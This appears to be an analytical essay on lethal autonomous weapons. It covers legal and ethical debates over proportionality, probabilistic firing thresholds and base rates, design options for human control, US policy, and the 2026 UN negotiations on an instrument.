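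Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that no programmer could prepare a robot for every situation in which attackers have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that a robot could not reproduce the psychological processes in human judgement. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took a similar view in a 2013 report that called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots, and added that decisions about life and death may require compassion and intuition. The philosopher Peter Asaro compared the decision to kill with a trial. In his view, a person has to deliberate before anyone is killed, so a death caused by an automatic process is arbitrary even if a person would have reached the same decision.

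The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguished the easy problem of choosing the weapon that will do the least collateral damage from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all, given the damage that remains. Software can solve the first, as Arkin's governor did when it attacked the convoy, but Sharkey knew of no measurement that could settle the second.

In a 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, the military lawyer Michael Schmitt pointed out that American forces already use a standard procedure to estimate civilian harm, and he thought a machine could do this too. A commander could give the weapon a conservative limit on civilian harm for each kind of target and adjust it as the battle developed. But he conceded that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage reliably in the near future. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that what matters is how consistently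 an agent, human or machine, meets a standard of conduct. MacIntosh goes further and argues that the values behind the rule of law favour automating the law's application.

The Protocol's wording partly supports both sides. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they are people. But a commander who sends out a drone has decided upon an attack, and she can judge its proportionality before the drone takes off. The practical question is how long her judgement remains valid. Suppose that on Monday the enemy's tanks need a bridge to reach a town, and destroying it would justify some risk to the family living beside it. By Tuesday the tanks have crossed another bridge, so the attack would achieve very little. A drone watching the first bridge could count the family correctly and still misjudge proportionality, because the military advantage depends on events elsewhere.

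Someone also has to choose limits like Schmitt's. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners reportedly needed Washington's approval for any strike they expected to kill about thirty or more civilians. That threshold determined who would decide on a strike but didn't settle whether thirty deaths were excessive.

The defenders are probably right that proportionality does not depend on a particular psychological process, since the tribunal's test concerns what an attacker could reasonably have expected. The critics' better argument is about context. Apart from Heyns's appeal to compassion, most of this dispute does not depend on whether soldiers have feelings.

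### A threshold for firing

A designer who automates part of the decision needs a rule for acting on uncertain evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the man is a lawful target, *V* the value of hitting a lawful target, and *H* the cost of killing someone the law protects. If holding fire scores zero, firing is better only when

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*H*

which is the same as

*p* > *H* / (*V* + *H*)

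If *H* is nine times *V*, the drone should fire only when *p* is above 0.9. In the earlier examples, where *V* was 10 and *H* was called *L*, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.83 for a penalty of 50 and 0.95 for a penalty of 200.

The next step is to estimate *p*. Suppose that the drone has a detector that is right 95% of the time, both about fighters and about civilians. It might seem that anyone it flags is 95% likely to be a fighter, but this depends on how many of the people in the area are fighters, known as the base rate. Out of 1,000 people:

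| Base rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 19 of 68 (28%) |
| 1 in 2 | 475 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 475 of 500 (95%) |

With a threshold of 0.9, the drone should fire at a flagged person in the second place but not in the first, although its detector is equally good in both. Much of what contextual understanding contributes is the base rate, which someone who knows the area might estimate from the time of day, recent fighting and who lives nearby. Valuation supplies *H*. If the base rate or *H* is badly wrong, even an excellent detector is not enough to protect the farmer.

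Better engineering can help, but where 1 person in 50 is a fighter, the detector would have to be right about 99.8% of the time before a flag alone justified firing. A flag from the 95% detector multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), raising them from 1:49 to 19:49. If the drone looked again and the second result were independent of the first, the odds would rise to 361:49, or 88%, which is still too low. The results would probably not be independent, because whatever made the farmer look like a fighter the first time is likely to do so again.

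A different kind of evidence may be more useful than another look. Suppose that 20% of the civilians in an area have animals with them, compared with 1% of the fighters. Seeing sheep with the man then divides the odds that he is a fighter by 20. Even where half the people are fighters, this lowers the probability from 95% to 49%, which cancels the effect of the flag. The drone can only make this correction if it detects the sheep and treats them as evidence.

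The base rate can become inaccurate once the drone is in use. If the drone records every man it kills as a fighter and nobody corrects it, its records will indicate that 100% of the people it flagged were fighters, even if the true figure was 28%. Fighters may also stop using the road after the first strike, leaving mostly farmers on it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula goes badly wrong when the target may be important. Suppose the man may be a senior commander, so the designer makes *V* ten times larger and leaves *H* unchanged. The threshold falls from 0.9 to 9/19, or 0.47, and the drone may fire at someone who is more likely than not to be a civilian. The law does not allow this, because a person does not lose the presumption of civilian status by resembling someone important. A designer could add a minimum probability that applies however large *V* becomes, but that minimum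 would then decide many of the cases, and somebody would have to choose it on grounds outside the formula.

A designer can also easily use the wrong probability. The drone has to estimate whether the man is a lawful target, but a system that detects fighters estimates only whether he is a fighter. If he is 95% likely to be a fighter, and there is a 10% chance that a fighter behaving as he does is surrendering, *p* is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and the drone should hold its fire.

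The formula covers one man at one moment. It has no term for a family in the house behind him, so it doesn't account for proportionality. Like the earlier table, it also omits options nobody thought to include, such as calling soldiers to capture him or sparing a lawful target out of mercy, as Orwell did.

A threshold of 0.9 also means that if the drone fired at 1,000 people whose estimated probability of being lawful targets was just 0.9, about 100 of them would be people the law protects. Any threshold short of certainty implies some such figure, though few armies would want to announce it. The real number could be much higher if the probabilities are wrong. A network that assigns 95% probability to its classifications may be right only 70% of the time in a valley unlike those in its training data. A program that mistakes a herder's staff for a rifle will also make the same mistake on every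 drone that runs it, whereas other soldiers may not repeat one soldier's mistake.

### A weapon that judges for itself

Someone or something has to estimate the base rate, notice the sheep and choose *H*. The weapon could be built to do all of this itself. Its software would estimate *p* from the whole scene, treat the legal prohibitions as fixed, and include emotion-like valuation that could interrupt an attack at the first sign of surrender. This design would appeal to someone who thinks that responsible choice needs valuation and understanding but not feeling. It could also keep working after jamming had cut every link to a human.

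Nobody could know in advance whether a weapon built to handle unforeseen cases would judge them well. If a weapon makes no errors in 3,000 tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only for cases like those in the tests. Attackers must also be able to foresee roughly what their weapons will do. According to the ICRC's summary, the draft that the UN expert group discussed in 2026 would have prohibited systems "where their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited". That prohibition might well cover a weapon that revised its own values during a mission.

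Armies don't test soldiers 3,000 times either, but commanders understand people far better than they understand a new kind of software, because they are people themselves and have commanded others.

### A weapon kept within bounds

A second approach is for people to make the value judgements beforehand and limit where, when and against what the weapon may operate. A commander might let a drone attack tanks in one valley for an hour. She would choose a valley where she expects no civilians, so the drone would need little more than the ability to recognise a tank. This design fits the view that a narrow task requires little contextual understanding.

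The ICRC's treaty position is a strict version of it. The ICRC would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and would ban any weapon that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" can trigger or whose target profile represents people. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses the same phrase to define them. The ICRC adds that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals might acquire such weapons, and police forces might use them against people even though human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Under this rule, the drone could attack a tank that came down the road but never the man with the rifle, whoever he was.

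Time limits can greatly reduce the chance that a weapon encounters civilians. If civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that none arrives is about 90% during a one-hour mission but only 9% during a day-long one. Yet the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the expert group's talks, records an ICRC delegate explaining that the measures under discussion set no precise limit on the area or the period. A state could therefore let a weapon operate across a whole province for a month and still call it bounded.

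The most serious objection to this design is that even tight limits leave exceptions inside them. A tank crew may surrender, or medics may reach a damaged tank. The commander settled the values in advance, and the drone cannot notice that they no longer fit. She can reduce this risk by shortening the mission and keeping a way to switch the weapon off, but tighter limits make the weapon less useful to her.

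### Approval of every attack

The remaining option is for a person to approve each attack. By the definition used here, the weapon would no longer be fully autonomous. This design suits anyone who thinks that only a being with felt emotion, or only a human being, should decide to kill. It would also let the person notice something the designers had not foreseen.

However, requiring an operator to approve each attack doesn't guarantee that he exercises judgement. In the place where 68 of every 1,000 people set off the detector, 19 of those 68 are fighters. If an operator correctly rejects 80% of the flagged civilians and never rejects a fighter, he still approves attacks on about 10 civilians along with the 19 fighters. Only 66% of the people he approves for attack are fighters, far below the threshold of 0.9. To do better, he would need time and information that the software did not provide.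 At ten minutes each, checking all 68 people would take more than eleven hours.

The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap* raises this objection about a recent American military operation. An admiral had confirmed that people made the final decision on strikes, but the article questions whether their authorisation amounted to meaningful control when an algorithm had produced the recommendation. The same doubt applies to the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. An operator who sees only a name and a score may also feel very little, so the design might not supply the emotion that some of its supporters want.

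Some tasks leave no time for approval. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate told the expert group that air defences may face threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. That is a good reason not to require approval against incoming missiles, but it applies poorly to the supply road, where the drone can usually wait.

Designers can combine these approaches. A commander could set the bounds, a person could approve each attack, and the machine could be allowed to stop an attack but never to start one. Errors in the machine's own judgement would then mostly let fighters escape. Those fighters might later kill soldiers, but the errors would not add to the danger for the farmer.

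### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's rules come closest to the bounded design. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

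The word "appropriate" could mean close supervision in a city and almost none at sea. The United States also prefers this flexibility in international law. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, US delegates have consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", while maintaining that human responsibility for obeying the law cannot pass to machines.

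### The elements agreed in 2026

The UN expert group finished its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) in Geneva on 4 September 2026. The group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument by consensus, but did not decide whether that instrument would be binding.

The elements define lethal autonomous weapons by what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair explained before the adoption that a weapon falls outside the definition if personnel have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. If they give it only a category of targets and leave it to find the members, it falls within the definition. A drone sent to hunt for any tank in a valley would therefore count, even if the valley is narrow.

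Governments argued most about the human role. The July draft required "human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered to the group on 1 September, lists what this involved, including a responsible chain of command; limits on targets, time, space and the number of attacks; a guarantee that only a person could change the mission; and a way to deactivate the weapon. During the final week the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead.

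According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate welcomed the new word order because the old phrase might suggest that people had to control the weapon continuously. People could instead exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings, and decisions about when to activate it. Britain also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one kind of control. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Under the new phrase, a geographical limit enforced by software can count as control if a person judges it adequate.

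The ICRC took a middle position in the same debate. Its delegate accepted that existing law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but argued that people must control its effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". Under this position, people could let a machine make decisions only in a situation they understood before sending it in.

Several provisions disappeared during the last days. Austria's delegate complained afterwards of late changes by a few delegations, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among those that weakened the text. The main differences are these:

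| Subject | July draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | Removed, though users must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |
| Design and development | Included | Removed |
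| Applicable law | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Law that applies in armed conflict |

The July draft required people to assess an attack ethically as well as legally, which might have left room for a commander to refuse a lawful attack because it appalled her. The final report removed ethical considerations, and the purpose of human judgement is now to ensure compliance with the law. The report therefore supports the claim that weapons need human contextual understanding much more clearly than any claim that they need human feeling.

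The report also seems unlikely to change anyone's obligations. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing law. According to another article from the Lieber Institute, the report does little more than restate that law. The chair called the report a "monumental result" when presenting it to governments a week after its adoption, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. Russia's delegate replied at the meeting that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control.

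### The October vote and the November conference

In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The resolution is not binding, but it shows how few governments were prepared to oppose negotiations openly.

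The 128 parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, so five votes against can block a proposal. The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. More than 95 countries supported a treaty during the week, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited by Anews. Khaama Press reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

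The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and will recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president explained that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. Press reports give its replacement as "develop" or "elaborate".

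The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had suggested that the General Assembly could host negotiations if states failed to reach consensus at the conference. No single government could veto a treaty in the Assembly. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and several governments that voted against the October resolution are developing these weapons.
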